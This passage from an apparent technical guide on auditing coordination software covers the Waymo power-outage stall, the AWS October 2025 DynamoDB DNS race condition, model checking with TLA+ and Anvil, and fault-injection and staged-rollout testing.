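Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a company manager as saying that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check, so an auditor should ask how safely the cars cross intersections with dark signals without it.

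Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, considers the incident a failure of operational management and thinks service should have stopped sooner. Waymo told the hearing that it had not cancelled trips immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. That is a reasonable aim for trips already under way, but it doesn't explain why the company kept accepting new trips for almost an hour after the requests surged.

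The legal scholar Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have caused longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. He calls this speculation, and only the request logs could confirm it. He also notes that clearing a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats each car separately.

Cyprus Mail reported that Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Cummings also wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Waymo disputes that the event raised safety or reliability issues for the commission's current rulemaking.

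Later events support the case for broader tests. After Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). But the state approved a large expansion of Waymo's service area in August (Maxwell, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused service in San Francisco again because several cars had caused jams on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Spare remote staff and an early decision to stop taking passengers could help during both power cuts and floods, whereas a setting for power cuts doesn't help on a flooded street.

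More than 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. An auditor can't tell from the number of cars alone whether they had the same problem as Waymo's. A backlog of requests stops cars one after another as the queue grows, while a lost connection or a faulty update can stop them at almost the same time, including cars that haven't made a request. To compare the two events, an auditor should plot the time of each stop against the length of the request queue, the state of the network and any recent software changes.

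### The rebound after an event

Batteries can cause a second overload by recharging too quickly. Suppose the hypothetical plant works perfectly, and 8,000 batteries deliver 3.75 kilowatts each from six to seven o'clock, for a total of 3.75 kilowatt-hours each. If they all start recharging from the grid at seven, at 5 kilowatts each, they will draw 40 megawatts for about 45 minutes, or slightly longer with losses.

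At seven, the grid loses 30 megawatts of supply and gains 40 megawatts of demand, a swing of 70 megawatts. As with the cheap-rate start, a short random delay would make the jump more gradual without lowering the peak. Spreading the recharging evenly over six hours would reduce the extra demand to about 5 megawatts.

The rebound could repeat if the grid operator responds by calling on the batteries again. A typical battery that began the evening with 6 kilowatt-hours now has 2.25, barely above its owner's reserve of 2. It can supply almost nothing, and whatever it supplies will add to the next recharge. An auditor should measure each event until the batteries are full again, and check that the coordinator controls the recharging as well as the discharge. The same checks apply after a power cut, when thousands of empty batteries may start charging as soon as the supply returns.

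### Checking that the system can recover

Retry delays should be random as well as increasing. Suppose 10,000 batteries lose their connection at the same time and each tries again after one minute, then two, then four. The waits get longer, but all 10,000 still retry at the same moments. If each one retries at a random time within five minutes, the platform receives about 33 attempts a second on average. The auditor should check the units' actual connection times, because one manufacturer may have left out the random delay.

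Every queue needs a limit, and every unit needs a safe response when the queue is full. For a robotaxi, that might mean pulling over before asking for help, so that a slow answer doesn't block a junction. The auditor should ask who receives an alert as the queue grows, and whether that person can stop new work without waiting for approval.

When capacity runs short, the system should drop or postpone its least important work, which engineers call load shedding. An order telling a battery to stop discharging should go ahead of a routine temperature report. Remote staff should help a car that is blocking an ambulance before one that is parked. A test needs to include enough urgent requests to fill the queue, since a priority system doesn't help if almost everything counts as urgent.

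After raising demand above capacity, the auditor should also return it to normal and measure how long the system takes to resume useful work. Processor activity is a poor measure of recovery, because a server answering only stale retries looks fully occupied. Isaacs and colleagues use quick mathematical models to find the settings most likely to fail, followed by simulations and then stress tests. They see little practical value in the model and simulation results unless tests on the real system confirm them.

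Finally, the operator should rehearse a restart from a complete stop. Staff first block outside requests while the core services start, then reconnect the units in groups, waiting for the queues to fall before each new group. Reconnecting everything at once could recreate the overload. The rehearsal should start with empty caches and a realistic backlog, and night-shift staff should run it from the written instructions.

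## Checking the coordination logic for errors of timing and order

Some faults appear only when two programs act in one particular order, so even a well-rehearsed restart won't reveal them. In a **race condition**, the result depends on which of several steps happens first, and at least one possible order gives a wrong result. A race condition in one of the coordinators at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, led to more than 14 hours of disruption on 19 and 20 October 2025.

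### The AWS outage of October 2025

The coordinator managed the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS) and gets back the numerical address of a machine that accepts requests. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that services of this size have hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, so software must keep them up to date.

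One program, the Planner, regularly produced a new plan for which machines should receive traffic and how much. Another, the Enactor, applied the plans. Three independent copies of the Enactor ran in separate groups of data centres, so that losing one wouldn't stop the updates. Before starting on a plan, a copy checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It then applied the plan to DynamoDB's names one at a time.

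Shortly before midnight Pacific time, one copy fell far behind. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained why in a talk (automatically transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*). Each name had a lock that let only one copy change it at a time, and a copy that found the lock taken waited before trying again. Normally this would happen to each copy about equally often, but that night the same copy found the lock taken several times in a row.

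While the delayed copy waited for the lock, the Planner issued many newer plans. A second copy applied one of these and started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied. At the same time, the delayed copy got the lock and replaced the new plan with its old one, relying on a check that had been correct at the start but was now out of date. The clean-up then deleted the old plan because of its age, although DynamoDB was now using it. This removed every address for the service's main name in the Northern Virginia region.

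The next plan should have repaired the damage quickly. But each update had to save a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that operators could go back to it. That plan no longer existed, and the software couldn't handle a pointer to nothing, so the whole update failed. No copy of the Enactor could complete an update, and engineers had to restore the records by hand.

The repair took 2 hours and 37 minutes. Howard said that one alarm had pointed directly to the cause but got lost among hundreds of others. Many of the repair tools relied on the Enactor, the part that had failed. The records also had random identifiers for names, which slowed down the tired engineers reading them.

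### How the disruption outlasted the repair

Other coordinators had gone wrong in the meantime, so the disruption continued for almost 12 hours after the addresses came back:

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers trace the problem to DynamoDB's DNS records |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the records; lease renewal begins and then collapses |
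| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit new work and start restarting the lease managers |
| 5:28 a.m. | All leases are active again; a backlog of network settings builds up |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers turn off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings reach new virtual servers at normal speed |
| 1:50 p.m. | The virtual server service, EC2, works normally |
| 2:20 p.m. | The last of the main disruptions ends |

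EC2 rents out virtual servers that run on Amazon's physical machines. A management program holds a lease on each machine and checks in every few minutes to keep it. These checks depended on DynamoDB, so they failed and the leases gradually expired during the night. Virtual servers already running continued to work, but EC2 couldn't start new ones on a machine without a lease.

When DynamoDB came back, the managers had so many leases to renew that the attempts timed out, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse, and it is a metastable failure like those in the previous section. Staff had no established procedure for it and eventually cleared the queues by restarting selected managers.

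The next bottleneck was the system that sends network settings to new virtual servers. Some servers went into use before their settings arrived, so health checks failed on equipment that was working. When a later check succeeded, the equipment went back into service, then failed another check. These repeated removals and returns slowed the health checks and triggered an automatic failover, which removed more healthy capacity. The errors stopped after engineers turned the failover off.

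In one smaller failure that night, AWS's support site locked out legitimate customers. The site could bypass an account system that failed to respond, but the system responded with invalid data instead. A test that only disconnects a dependency would miss this. In another, some customers of the data warehouse service Redshift couldn't run queries in any region for about an hour and a half, because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in Northern Virginia. That dependency belongs on the map of what the units share.

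AWS turned off the DNS automation worldwide, since the same race condition could have occurred in any region. It promised to fix the race and add protections against incorrect plans. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, test lease recovery at scale, and limit new work based on queue length. Howard said the corrected DNS software was running in every region by 28 October.

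### A model of the race

An auditor can search for races with **model checking**, which examines every state that a simplified description of a system can reach. This description, the model, consists of variables that record the state, the steps that can change them, and **invariants**, which are statements about the system that must always be true. The checking software tries every possible step from the starting state, then from each resulting state, until it finds no new states. If an invariant fails, the software prints the steps that led to the failure.

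A small model of the DNS race needs only these variables:

- *latest*, the newest version the Planner has published
- *current*, the version in use
- *highest*, the highest version any copy has applied
- *deleted*, the set of deleted versions
- for each copy of the Enactor, the version it holds and its next step

The Planner can publish a new version at any time. An idle copy can pick up the latest version if it is newer than *current*. A copy that has done this can write its version, which becomes *current*. After writing version *v*, the copy can clean up by deleting every version up to *v* − 3. (The gap of three is invented to keep the example short.)

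The model has two invariants:

- **Deletion invariant:** the plan in use is never deleted, or *current ∉ deleted*.
- **Version invariant:** the version in use never goes backwards, or *current = highest*.

The version invariant needs the variable *highest* because an invariant describes one moment, whereas "never goes backwards" compares two.

Suppose plan 1 is in use and the Enactor has two copies, A and B. This sequence breaks both invariants:

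| Step | Plan in use | Highest applied | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Planner publishes plan 2 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 2. A picks up plan 2 and finds that 2 is above 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 3. The Planner publishes plans 3, 4 and 5 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 4. B picks up plan 5 and finds that 5 is above 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 5. B writes plan 5 | 5 | 5 | None |
| 6. A writes plan 2 | **2** | **5** | None |
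| 7. B deletes every plan up to 5 − 3 = 2 | **2** | 5 | **1, 2** |

The version invariant fails at step 6 and the deletion invariant at step 7. Both checks were correct when made, but A acted on its result after the facts had changed. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The purchasing agent described earlier, which checked its spending limit only once, made the same error.

AWS already used locks and transactions, but neither prevented the overwrite. A lock stops two copies from writing at once, but a plan can still go out of date while the copy holding it waits. A transaction ensures that an update takes effect completely or not at all, but the update can still come from an old plan.

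Ordinary tests are unlikely to find such a sequence because the steps can run in so many orders. If two copies each pick up a plan, write it and clean up once, their six steps can interleave in 20 ways. Three copies can interleave in 1,680 ways, and four in 369,600. The rare orders may also need unusual delays, which a test on an idle machine won't produce. According to Howard, a test of this code might run a million times without hitting the order that causes the failure.

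### Checking the version at the moment of writing

Making the comparison part of the write prevents the overwrite. The instruction becomes "write version *v* only if *v* is above *current*", and the database carries it out as one **atomic** step, which no other step can interrupt. At step 6, the database would compare 2 with 5 and reject A's plan.

This change also protects the plan in use from deletion. Every successful write now raises *current*, so it never falls. A copy that cleans up after writing version *v* deletes only versions up to *v* − 3. Since *current* is at least *v* by then, the clean-up can't delete the plan in use. No copy can bring a deleted plan back into use either, because that plan's version would be lower than *current*.

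Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, already works in a similar way. Sun, Ma and colleagues explain in *Anvil* that Kubernetes gives each stored object a version number, and that a request to change the object takes effect only if it passes a version check.

But operators sometimes need to return to an old plan when a new one is faulty. Under the version check, they would have to publish the old plan's contents under a new number. An auditor should therefore look for emergency tools that write directly to the records, which bypass the check and invalidate the argument above. Howard also said that AWS's design had allowed for an older plan to take effect briefly, since a newer one would soon replace it. The version invariant is stricter than that design, so the auditor and operator need to agree on whether the system requires it.

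The same check helps when messages to units arrive out of order. Suppose a coordinator sends a battery order 17, "discharge", and then order 18, "stop". If the network delivers a duplicate of order 17 last, the battery starts discharging again. If the battery stores the number 18 and rejects any order with a lower number, it will stay off. It must keep that number through a restart, or an old order could take effect after a power cut.

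### Published models of the AWS race

Within weeks of the outage, two engineers published formal models of it on their blogs. In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) used a checker called Spin to model one Planner and two copies of the Enactor. Spin stored 23,201 states and reported a sequence in which the faster copy applies plan 4 and begins its clean-up, deleting plans 1 and 2 but skipping plan 3 as too recent. The slower copy then puts plan 3 into use, and the faster one resumes its clean-up and deletes that plan. Making the relevant statements atomic removed the error.

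*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) started from ChatGPT's translation of Younas's model into TLA+, a mathematical language for describing systems. The translation treated all of the Enactor's work as one atomic step, and the checker found no race. When the work was split into separate steps for receiving, applying and cleaning up, the checker found it. A model can therefore pass because its steps are too large, so an auditor should check, for each step, whether the real system can pause partway through.

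Both models show that the system described in AWS's public summary contains the race. They aren't independent confirmations, because both rely on that summary and one derives from the other. After the outage, AWS built its own TLA+ model from design documents and comments in the code. According to Kazuya's transcript, that model showed that the original design was correct, but the code had gradually departed from it. The public summary describes the system as it was running, which would explain why models based on it contain a race that the original design did not.

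### Safety and liveness

The deletion and version invariants are **safety** properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. A **liveness** property requires that something good eventually happens. One liveness property for the DNS system might be "whenever the Planner publishes a plan, that plan or a newer one eventually takes effect". The AWS system violated this property too after the deletion, because no copy of the Enactor could apply another plan.

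An audit needs to check both safety and liveness properties. A coordinator that never sends any orders would satisfy many safety properties, but it would be useless. A safeguard can also cause a liveness failure. If a faulty Planner numbers a plan 9,000,000 instead of 900, the version check will reject every later plan until somebody resets the number.

A finite record, such as the seven steps above, can prove that a system broke a safety property but not that it broke a liveness property, because the required event might still happen after the record ends. To find a liveness violation, a model checker looks for a loop that the system could repeat forever without making progress.

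Liveness also depends on assumptions about the system's environment. If the network loses every message, no coordinator can deliver an order, so a model usually includes a fairness assumption, such as "a step that remains possible will eventually happen". The auditor should read these assumptions closely, because a strong enough one can make almost any liveness property true.

"Eventually" has no time limit, so a battery that responds after a week satisfies "every order eventually gets a response". If the contract allows ten seconds, the requirement should be "no order ever goes unanswered for more than ten seconds", which is a safety property. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) point out in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* that TLA+ can express such limits, but they considered them unrealistic for AWS because its networks, disks and operating systems don't guarantee response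 times.

Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, note that metastable failures don't fit neatly into either category. An overloaded server answering stale requests may break no rule of logic and may even make some progress. AWS has increasingly used simulation to study this behaviour.

### When there are too many states to check

The number of states grows rapidly as a model gets larger, a problem called **state explosion**. If each unit can be idle, busy or offline, two units have 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, and 20 units have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. A computer that checks a million combinations a second would need almost an hour for 20 units and about six and a half years for 30. For the hypothetical plant's 8,000 batteries, the number of combinations has 3,817 digits.

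The simplest solution is to check a small instance, such as two copies of the Enactor and a few plans. Many ordering errors need only two or three participants, but the limits must be large enough for the error to occur. In the model above, the error requires A's plan to be at least version 2, and B's clean-up reaches version 2 only after B has written version 5. If the model stopped at plan 4, the deletion invariant would never fail and the checker would miss the fault that caused the outage. An auditor should ask what limits were used and see whether raising them changes the result.

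Symmetry can reduce the work much further. If 20 units are interchangeable, the checker needs to track only how many are idle, busy and offline, not which ones. That reduces 3.5 billion combinations to 231. For 8,000 identical batteries, it leaves about 32 million, which a computer can handle. But if ten of the 20 units come from one manufacturer and ten from another, and the two makes behave differently, the checker must count each group separately, which raises the number of combinations from 231 to 66 × 66 = 4,356. This reduction can disappear if every unit has its own settings.

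Engineers can also divide a proof into parts. Two separate groups of ten units have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations each, so checking them separately means checking about 118,000. The engineers must state what each group relies on the other to do, then show that the other does it. For example, the Enactor relies on the Planner never using the same version number twice. If nobody checks the Planner for that, the proof has a gap even though both halves may look complete.

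The fourth approach is a proof that covers any number of units. It shows that the invariant is true at the start and that no step can make it false. The argument for checking the version at the moment of writing has this form, and it holds for three copies or 3,000. But finding a proof can take far longer than running a checker, and a person can easily overlook a step. Software can check a proof for mistakes if engineers write out every detail.

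If the coordinator is an AI agent, an auditor can model it as able to issue any order, then check whether the surrounding software refuses the unsafe ones. This check doesn't measure how often the agent will choose well. Proofs about neural networks themselves need the methods covered in "Testing coordinators and units that are AI models".

### Evidence from industry

Amazon's experience provides some of the best published evidence that model checking finds serious errors. By 2015 its engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and Newcombe and colleagues give results for six components:

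| Component | Lines in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Storage service S3, network algorithm | 804 | Two bugs, then others in proposed optimisations |
| S3, moving data in the background | 645 | One bug, then another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB, copying data and tracking group members | 939 | Three bugs, with sequences of up to 35 steps |
| Disk storage service EBS, managing volumes | 102 | Three bugs |
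| Internal lock manager, shared data structure | 223 | No bugs found, but a liveness bug missed |
| Internal lock manager, copying data and reconfiguring | 318 | One bug, and one optimisation verified |

A model checker running on ten machines with eight processor cores each found one of the DynamoDB bugs, which could have lost customers' data. Design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had missed this bug, and the shortest sequence that exposed it had 35 steps. The engineers missed a liveness bug in the lock manager because they had checked only safety.

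New users typically needed two to three weeks to learn TLA+ and get useful results. This estimate comes from engineers who were promoting the method inside their company, and nobody compared similar teams with and without it. But a sequence of steps that breaks an invariant is strong evidence by itself, because other engineers can check it against the design.

Some AWS engineers found TLA+ hard to learn, so the company also developed P, a language in which programmers describe a system as state machines that exchange messages. Brooker and Desai report that P helped engineers remove several design errors when AWS changed S3 so that a reader always sees the latest completed write. Modeling also let engineers shorten a database protocol from two network round trips to one and a half without weakening its safety properties.

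None of this prevented the October 2025 outage, because the DNS system had no formal model at the time, although some of DynamoDB's other components did. When an operator mentions formal verification, the auditor should therefore mark on the map which components it covers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* reports that AWS now plans to use formal methods for systems like the DNS service.

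Researchers have also studied Kubernetes controllers, which are programs that repeatedly compare the actual state of a group of servers with the desired one and correct any difference. *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (2022) presents a testing tool that found 46 serious safety and liveness bugs in ten popular controllers. The developers had confirmed 35 of them. *Kivi* (2023) instead applies model checking to controllers and their settings, exploring every order in which the modelled controllers and events can interact.

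The Anvil project went further and proved properties of the controllers' actual code. Sun and colleagues wrote three controllers, for the programs ZooKeeper, RabbitMQ and FluentBit, with features comparable to those of widely used versions. The main property they proved is that if the desired state stops changing, the system eventually reaches it and stays there. For every desired state *d*:

*□(□desire(d) ⇒ ◇□match(d))*

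Here □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". *Desire(d)* means that the user currently wants state *d*, and *match(d)* means that the servers are in state *d*.

A typical bug that breaks this property appears after a crash. Suppose a controller has to create a network service, then a settings file, then the application, and it crashes after the first task. When it restarts, it checks only whether the network service exists, finds that it does, and skips the settings file. The system will never reach the desired state, however many times the controller runs.

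The three controllers contain 3,940 lines of working code and needed 23,975 lines of proof, or about six lines of proof per line of code. Each controller took around two and a half person-months to write and verify. The verifier checks each one in under three minutes on a laptop, so engineers can repeat the check after every change.

The proofs exposed errors that tests had missed. A crash-related bug in the team's own ZooKeeper controller led them to a similar bug in an established controller that had already gone through extensive fault-injection testing. In the RabbitMQ controller, a naming rule copied from the official version could give two clusters the same name for a network service. The controller would then keep changing the service to suit each cluster in turn. An auditor of a virtual power plant could look for the same kind of conflict, such as two programs setting different charging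 limits for one battery.

### What a proof leaves out

A controller with a valid proof can still fail if the proof rests on a wrong assumption. Sun and colleagues ran 993 functional tests and 854 crash tests on their verified controllers and found one bug, which caused a controller to get stuck. They had assumed that ZooKeeper would respond properly to certain requests, but it may not if it is misconfigured.

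Anvil also assumes that crashes and network faults eventually stop, and it can't rule out conflicts with other controllers that its model doesn't include. The trusted parts, which people have to check by other means, total about 10,000 lines of code, including the framework itself. Most of them connect the verified code to Kubernetes. An auditor should compare each assumption with records from the real system. For example, if a model assumes that clocks agree to within a second, the auditor can measure whether they do.

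The specification may also be wrong or incomplete. Suppose the Planner publishes plan 6 with no addresses, and a copy of the Enactor applies it correctly. Nothing has deleted the plan in use and the version has gone up, so both invariants hold, but customers can't reach DynamoDB. The model needs a third invariant, that the plan in use contains at least one working address. Model checking won't reveal the missing invariant, so the auditor should compare the list of invariants with the losses agreed at the start of the audit.

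Finally, the code may differ from the model. When engineers asked how they could know that the code matched a verified design, Newcombe and colleagues answered, "we do not know". This difference mattered in the DNS system ten years later. Howard said that even a formal model made at the beginning would not necessarily have helped, because the design was sound and the code had changed.

Engineers can narrow this gap in several ways. They can use Anvil to prove that each step of the code corresponds to a step in the model, although this is practical only for software written with such proofs in mind. PObserve, a tool AWS built in 2023, compares logs from a running system with the behaviour that a P model allows, but it can check only sequences that have occurred. After the outage, AWS also used an AI assistant, Amazon Q, to compare the DNS code with the new model. It found the differences that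 had led to the race and others that were only simplifications in the model, so engineers had to judge which ones mattered. The assistant later reported that the corrected code had solved the problem, but such a report is closer to a code review than to a proof.

An auditor who receives a model should run the checker rather than accept a certificate, and check whether the code has changed since the model was written. They should also put a known error into a copy of the model, for instance by separating the version check from the write. If the checker still finds no violation, the steps are too large, the limits are too small, or an invariant is missing.

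## Simulation and fault injection, and how much testing is enough

Model checking examines a description of the coordinator, so an auditor also needs evidence from the software as it runs. A test campaign gathers this evidence in five stages: simulation, simulation with real hardware attached, fault injection in a test system, limited fault injection in the live system, and release to a small share of units. Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see how the system responds. Each stage is more realistic than the last, but mistakes are also more harmful, so engineers should find as many faults as they can in the early stages.

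### Simulation

In a simulation, the real coordinator software sends orders to simulated units. Engineers can simulate thousands of evenings in a day, including a heat wave during which a cloud region fails, without risk to customers. Brooker and Desai describe a stricter form used at AWS, called deterministic simulation. It runs a whole distributed system in one thread and controls every source of randomness, including timing and the order of messages. Engineers could use it to force the rare sequence of events that deleted DynamoDB's addresses, then repeat that sequence exactly after each attempted fix.

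A simulation contains only the behaviour that somebody programmed into it. If the simulated batteries always stop when told to, no run will show that a real battery might not.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Random simulation finds rare failures slowly, because nearly every run ends without one. **Adaptive stress testing** instead uses a search algorithm to look for the most likely path to a failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of approaching aircraft and tells them how to change height. Each aircraft carries its own copy of the software, and the copies exchange messages so that two aircraft don't both climb.

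The simulator drew the pilots' ordinary manoeuvres at random. The search controlled the random numbers and scored each run:

- if the run ended in a failure, *score = Σ log p(xₜ) + R*
- if it did not, *score = Σ log p(xₜ) − d*

Here *p(xₜ)* measures how likely the random manoeuvre at step *t* was, *R* is a fixed reward for reaching a failure, and *d* is the closest distance between the aircraft. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a failure that needs only common manoeuvres scores higher than one that needs unlikely ones. The distance guides the search before it has found any failure. The algorithm spends more of its runs on opening manoeuvres that have scored well, while still trying others. It needs no access to the internal state of ACAS X, which the researchers had only as a compiled program.

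The search found near-collisions, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

With three aircraft, the search exposed a coordination error that no test with two could have revealed. Aircraft agree in pairs on which will climb and which will descend, so one that is near two others can receive contradictory messages. Normally it stays level and the others fly around it. But in some runs all three received contradictory messages, and ACAS X told them all to follow the same climb rate. They obeyed and kept converging without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were addressing it.

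The 18% and 25% figures are not failure rates, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near-collision and the algorithm was searching for one. In a separate set of nearly six million simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters, roughly 20% less often than TCAS, the older system. The search also can't prove safety, because it may have missed a near-collision in the 82 two-aircraft encounters where it found none.

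A variant of the method compares two versions of a system by looking for situations in which only one of them fails. Out of 2,700 starting situations, Lee and colleagues found 10 that led to a near-collision with ACAS X but not TCAS, and 22 that led to one with TCAS but not ACAS X. An auditor could use this variant to compare the battery plant's software before and after an update. The search would choose which batteries drop out and which messages arrive late, and *d* would be the plant's margin above its minimum output.

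### Attaching real hardware

Next, engineers connect real devices to the simulation. For the hypothetical plant, a laboratory might install twelve batteries, two from each of six manufacturers, and simulate the grid and the other 9,988. Power equipment supplies the batteries with the voltage and frequency the simulator calculates. This setup can reveal a battery that reads 18:00 in the wrong time zone, acknowledges an order without delivering power, or disconnects at a lower voltage than its data sheet specifies.

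The devices run in real time, so an hour-long event takes an hour to test. Twelve batteries are also too few to overload a login server, and new batteries on a laboratory network may behave better than five-year-old ones behind household routers.

### Causing faults in a test system

A test system is a full copy of the coordinator and its databases, with a realistic number of simulated units. Engineers can use it to test faults that would be too dangerous to cause in the live system, such as the loss of every lease. After its 2025 outage, AWS promised to test this fault at scale. The copy may still differ from the live system in its settings, data or load, so the auditor should ask for a list of the differences.

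These faults matter most for coordination:

| Fault | How to cause it | What to look for in the battery plant |
|---|---|---|
| Lost messages | Drop every "stop" order to 100 batteries | Discharge continues after the event |
| Late messages | Hold back meter readings for 20 seconds | Output swings above and below the target |
| Repeated messages | Deliver an old "discharge" order again | A stopped battery starts again |
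| Reordered messages | Deliver "stop" before "discharge" | A battery carries out the older order |
| Stale data | Supply charge levels from an hour ago | Orders go to empty batteries |
| Wrong clocks | Set one platform ten minutes slow | Power arrives late, or leases expire at different times |
| Loss of many units | Disconnect every battery of one make | Other batteries exceed their limits, or reconnection overloads the platform |

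Small faults deserve as much attention as large ones. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study by Yuan and colleagues, which found that mishandled non-fatal errors had triggered 92% of the catastrophic failures in the distributed systems it examined. Engineers should slow parts down as well as stop them. A server with a slow network card can still send its health reports on time, so the coordinator may not replace it.

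Wrong data can do more damage than a crash. In *Mutiny! How does Kubernetes fail, and what can we do about it?*, Barletta, Cinque and colleagues (2024) first tested Kubernetes with ordinary fault-injection tools, and it recovered every time. They then injected about 9,000 faults into the data that Kubernetes stores about itself, for instance by flipping single bits or dropping messages. About 3% of these faults made the whole cluster fail, and another 24% gave a service too few or too many resources. In more than 85% of the experiments, the user received no error message. Because the faults were deliberate, the 3% doesn't predict how often a cluster will fail in use. But a test report that covers only crashes and delays has probably left out the faults that Kubernetes tolerates least.

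### Automated tests of Kubernetes controllers

Random faults can also miss an error because they occur at the wrong moment. Sieve, the tool presented in *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers*, chooses the moment from a record of a normal run. It crashes a controller partway through a task, shows it an old state of the cluster, or hides a change from it. One of the 46 bugs it found appeared only if the controller crashed within a particular 0.7-millisecond window of a 440-second test. A crash at a random time would hit that window about once in 630,000 runs, which would take almost nine years of continuous testing.

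Sieve detects errors by comparing how the cluster changes with and without the fault. This comparison flagged 45 of the 46 bugs, while searching the logs for error messages flagged five. Stale data accounted for 19 bugs, more than any other kind of fault. Developers had fixed 22 of the 46 bugs when the paper appeared. For two bugs, Sieve showed that the first fix was incomplete.

Another tool, Acto, addresses a different weakness, that developers mostly test a controller from a fresh installation. In *Acto*, Gu, Sun and colleagues examined 50 controller projects and found that only 17 had any tests of the whole system. In four that they studied closely, those tests changed about 1 to 2% of the available settings. Acto changes every setting at least once, moving the system from one state to the next and checking that it reaches each one. It found 56 new bugs in eleven controllers, and developers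 confirmed 42 of them and fixed 30.

Sieve and Acto treat all applications alike, which leaves a large gap in what they test. Gu (2026), in *Reliable Cloud System Management*, examined 412 real failures in 13 controllers and attributed 42% to how the controller handled the particular application it managed, such as a database. A third tool, OAT, tests settings specific to the application and causes faults inside it. OAT found 86 new bugs in six mature controllers, and 63% of them appeared in ways that the study of past failures had not recorded. When a tool finds no bugs, the result is therefore evidence only about the kinds of fault that the tool can cause.

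### An experiment in the live system

Only the live system has the real settings, devices, customers and staff. AWS uses the term chaos engineering for experiments that inject failures in a controlled way to build confidence that a system can withstand them. In the hypothetical plant, an experiment might test what happens when a manufacturer's platform loses contact with its batteries in the middle of an event:

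1. **Define normal operation.** Over the past 20 events, the plant's output has stayed within 1% of the 30 megawatts ordered.
2. **Predict the response.** The engineers write down that 200 batteries will stop when they lose contact, and output will fall by 0.75 megawatts. After three missed reports, the coordinator will raise the other 7,800 orders from 3.75 to about 3.85 kilowatts, and output will recover.
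3. **Limit who is affected.** The engineers pick the 200 at random from customers who have agreed, with no more than two on any street, and choose a mild evening. They will end the test if output leaves the range of 29 to 31 megawatts or any battery reaches its owner's reserve. The means of ending it must not depend on the platform under test.
4. **Cause the fault.** At 18:20, they block all messages to and from the 200 batteries for ten minutes.
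5. **Compare.** They check the meters against the prediction and against 200 similar batteries that kept their connection.
6. **Restore.** They remove the block, confirm that all 200 batteries accept new orders, and watch until they have recharged.

If output rises to 30.75 megawatts instead of falling, the disconnected batteries have kept discharging and the coordinator has replaced power that was never lost. This surplus is harmless, but if the same fault hit all 5,200 batteries that share one manufacturer's software, the other 2,800 would rise to their 5-kilowatt limit and add 3.5 megawatts that nobody had ordered. Some of that power could go to streets whose transformers were already fully loaded.

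A live experiment can't safely include the most severe faults, so it provides little evidence about them. The number of experiments is also a weak measure of the quality of testing. Brooker and Desai report that Amazon.com ran 733 fault-injection experiments before its Prime Day sale in 2024. An auditor would want to know the predicted result of each one and which predictions were wrong.

### Releasing to a small share of units

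A staged release sends new software to perhaps 1% of units, then 5%, 25% and the rest, with a pause after each stage to check the results. It can reveal faults that occur only on old devices or unusual home networks, provided the first group is a random sample that includes every make, rather than a set of employees' homes.

The first group can easily be too small. If an update disables one battery in 100, a group of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of the affected batteries. With 300, the chance falls to 5%. A one-week pause will also miss a fault that appears when the clocks change.

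Some failures depend on how many units have the update. If new software makes batteries start charging in the same second, the grid operator may not notice the extra half megawatt from the first 100 batteries, but it will notice 50 megawatts from all 10,000. Before each expansion of the rollout, engineers should simulate the whole fleet using the behaviour they measured in the first group.

The plan also relies on being able to undo the update. Ten of the bugs that Acto found left a controller unable to recover, even when the tool tried to restore the previous settings. A common cause was that the controller waited for the system to be stable before accepting any new instruction, including the one that would have made it stable. Engineers should therefore test rollback from a failed state as well as a healthy one.

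### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

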